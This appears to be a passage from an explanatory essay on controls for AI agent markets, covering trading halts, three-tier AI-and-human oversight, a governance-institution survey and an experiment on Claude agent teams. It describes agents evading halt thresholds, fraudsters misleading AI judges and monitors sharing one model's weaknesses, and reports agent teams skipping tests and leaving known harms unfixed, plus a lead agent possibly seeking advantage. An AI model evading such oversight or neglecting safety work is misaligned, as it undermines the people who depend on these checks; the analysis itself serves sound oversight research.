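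Trading halts on stock exchanges have a mixed record, which suggests that they work best against loops between programs and less well against price falls with a real cause. Eisen's two booksellers were caught in such a loop, and a rule that froze any price that doubled within a week would have ended it within days.

An exchange can halt a market because every order passes through it. No single operator handles every transaction across several blockchains, card networks and agent platforms. A facilitator could stop submitting payments, but its customers could switch to another one, and a halt in one place might move the rush of transactions elsewhere.

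Agents may also learn where the threshold is. If a halt is triggered at 100 payments a minute for each agent, an operator with 40 agents can make 3,960 by keeping each at 99. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want thresholds that change and that market participants don't know. This would make evasion harder, but it would also make it difficult for an honest firm to comply, or to argue afterwards that a halt was a mistake.

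### AI judges first, people last

*Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues, describes a three-tier system designed to match the speed of agents without leaving every decision to software.

1. AI overseers watch transactions as they happen, enforce simple rules and flag anything unusual.
2. Automated judges examine the flagged cases. They can temporarily freeze an account or payment while they collect evidence.
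3. Human experts decide the cases that are new, complicated or especially serious.

In an invented example, 100 of a million daily payments are fraudulent. The overseers flag 90 of those and 1 percent of the honest payments, for a total of 10,089, over 99 percent of which are honest. If the automated judges clear 95 percent of the flagged honest payments and pass on all the fraud, people have about 590 cases to review. At 15 minutes each, that is a day's work for 18 or 19 people, whereas checking every payment would take more than 31,000 people.

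The system is therefore feasible only if the automated judges are good, and their mistakes would be hard to see because a fraud they wrongly clear never reaches a person. Freezing every flagged payment during an investigation would delay about 10,000 honest ones a day. Fraudsters can also write messages designed to mislead an AI judge, which is why *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends that independent bodies supply the judges and test them strictly.

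That paper's wider plan has four layers of defence: market rules, safety standards for each agent, monitoring and outside regulation. It assumes the layers mostly fail for different reasons. If each layer misses 20 percent of attacks independently, only 0.16 percent get past all four. But if half of each layer's misses come from one shared weakness, at least 10 percent get past all four. Agents, overseers and judges that run on the same language model could easily share such a weakness. Tomašev and colleagues present the plan as a call for research and say that many of its parts do not yet exist in practice.

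### Enforcement without courts

Most of these controls need an institution to operate them. In *Governance by Design*, Anbang Ruan examined which institutions already exist around OpenClaw, the software behind most of Moltbook's agents. The method comes from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who argued that every lasting society must obtain resources, pursue common goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Ruan divided each function into four institutions, such as a legislature or a judiciary, and asked four questions about each institution, for 64 items in total.

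In a survey of more than fifty projects, 12 of the 64 items (19 percent) counted as present. An item counted only if it had a published specification or dedicated infrastructure, a documented case of use, and a purpose specific to governance.

| Question about each of the 16 institutions | Institutions that qualified |
|---|---|
| Does it have the technical means to work? | 9 |
| Does it actively do its job? | 3 |
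| Does it coordinate with other institutions? | 0 |
| Does it follow written values or principles? | 0 |

The economic institutions had 5 of their 16 items, the political institutions and those for holding members together had 3 each, and those for preserving values had 1. Stricter scoring lowered the total from 12 to 11, and more generous scoring raised it to 19.

Ruan found that the OpenClaw ecosystem enforced rules but had no process for adjudicating disputes. Its skill directory scans uploads for malicious code and can hide them automatically, but a developer whose harmless skill is hidden has no court or formal appeals process to turn to. Agents could also pay each other over x402, but no body decided how to raise and spend money on shared needs, such as audits or dispute resolution. Ruan found much the same gaps in agent wallets, job markets and protocols outside OpenClaw, and plausibly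 suggests that they exist because companies can earn fees from payments but can seldom make money from constitutional rules.

The overall pattern is more convincing than the exact score. Two researchers scored the items independently and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But kappa measures how consistently they applied the criteria, and does not establish that an agent economy needs these 64 things. The paper also describes its 19 percent figure as a maximum in one place and a lower bound in another. A low score does not mean that agents operate without any government, since their owners are still subject to ordinary courts and tax offices.

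Ruan also warns that a partial repair can do harm. If a registry gains the power to expel agents before an appeals process exists, it can exclude people who have no way to object. On this view, an appeals body should be set up before stronger penalties are introduced, or at least at the same time.

### Giving one agent responsibility

Inside a company, an institution can be as small as one agent with a clearly defined duty. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an agent makes a difference in *Aligning AI Teams*. In their main experiment, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than 1,000 dollars per patient on average, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and even a program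 that treated only the 27 needed to reach the target would have cost 1,445 dollars per patient.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. They tested each model in each arrangement about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore cannot predict a team's behaviour by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different task.

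This table gives the average improvement in the sepsis task over the ordinary team, across all five models.

| Arrangement | Increase in share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points |
| Team with a group chat | 12 points (could be chance) |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 points |

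The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, with responsibility for the whole program and authority to change anyone's files. A lead with a written specification was the most reliable arrangement, although on the news task it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. Reviews by the manager, the programmers or special reviewers did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system.

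Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program and to fix the harm they found. When the researchers controlled for testing, discovery and attempted repairs, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24 points to 4. This explanation worked less well for the news task. It also relies on another Claude model's reading of the transcripts. The researchers had told that model how each run ended, which may have influenced its judgements even though they instructed it not to let this happen.

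The result supports a measure that takes little effort for companies that use teams of agents. It is less informative about markets, because all the agents shared a goal and none had anything to sell. In the lenient code review case, a lead with access to both the queue and the reviews might notice the connection. But the lead would also be an agent, so it might seek a better place in the queue too.

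### The case for open systems

Supporters of permissionless systems, which anyone can use without approval, can cite the best evidence so far about agent payments. Ling and colleagues examined x402 payments without needing anyone's consent and showed that most were not evidence of real trade. Outsiders can't check payments in Amazon's private logs or on a card network in the same way. An open ledger lets researchers, journalists and rival companies look for problems that a single overseer may miss or prefer to ignore.

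Open systems also avoid giving one registrar control over who may trade. Tomašev and colleagues describe identifiers that an agent or its owner controls without a central authority, and credentials that any marketplace can sign to confirm an agent's record. A buyer can then decide which marketplaces to trust. But one person can create thousands of identifiers. Requiring proof that a unique human is behind each account would limit this, but some versions require an iris scan, which many people may reasonably refuse.

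Strict registration could also enlarge the shadow economy, because each extra fee or check gives agents more reason to trade off the record. The same objection applies to the small tax on interactions between agents that *Distributional AGI Safety* considers as a way to discourage spam. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that such a tax has risks. They also raise the related risk that customers may choose careless agents if safety checks make careful ones slower and more expensive.

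In a 2002 study of 85 countries, Djankov and colleagues found larger unofficial economies where starting a business took more official steps. This doesn't prove the steps caused the hidden trade, since weak governments may produce both. For agents, the effect of adding registration steps would depend on whether private trade remained cheap and whether registration brought benefits, such as access to better customers or a way to recover lost money.

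*Virtual Agent Economies* mentions the possibility of outlawing trade with unregistered agents. A ban would be easiest to enforce against large companies, which already keep records, and hardest against the anonymous operators it is meant to reach. Giving slower service to agents without an ID, an approach from *IDs for AI Systems*, seems a better starting point for low-value trade. The argument for requiring a known owner or a substantial bond is much stronger for work that could injure someone, such as work on a shelf's load limits.

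### Which control catches which failure

| Control | Failure it would catch | What it would miss | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID linked to a legal owner | A victim can't find who runs an agent | Borrowed identities, unregistered agents | Prototype only |
| Tamper-evident log | Someone alters a record after an accident | False or missing entries | Method is sound; little evidence from agent markets |
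| Comparison of separate logs | Two agents exchange favours inside a company | Favours too rare to stand out | Reasoning only |
| Estimate from computing use | A large amount of unlogged activity | Favours that use little computing | Reasoning only |
| Spending limit | An agent overspends, or a thief drains its wallet | Bad purchases within the limit, favours without payment | Strong if the wallet enforces it |
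| Signed mandate | A dispute over whether the customer gave permission | Permission with badly chosen conditions | Signature is checkable; effect on disputes unknown |
| Bond | An anonymous seller cheats | Misconduct that nobody detects | Reasoning only |
| Separate currency | A crash among agents spreads to ordinary markets | Harm through actions or information | Reasoning only |
| Trading halt | Programs react to each other in a fast loop | Falls with a real cause, trade that moves elsewhere | Mixed, from stock exchanges |
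| Three-tier oversight | More suspicious payments than people can check | Errors that agents and AI judges share | No test on an agent market |
| Independent appeals body | A registrar or platform punishes the wrong agent | Misconduct that nobody reports | Survey found none around OpenClaw |
| Safety lead with a written specification | Every agent leaves a problem to another | Collusion that includes the lead | Experiments with Claude teams |
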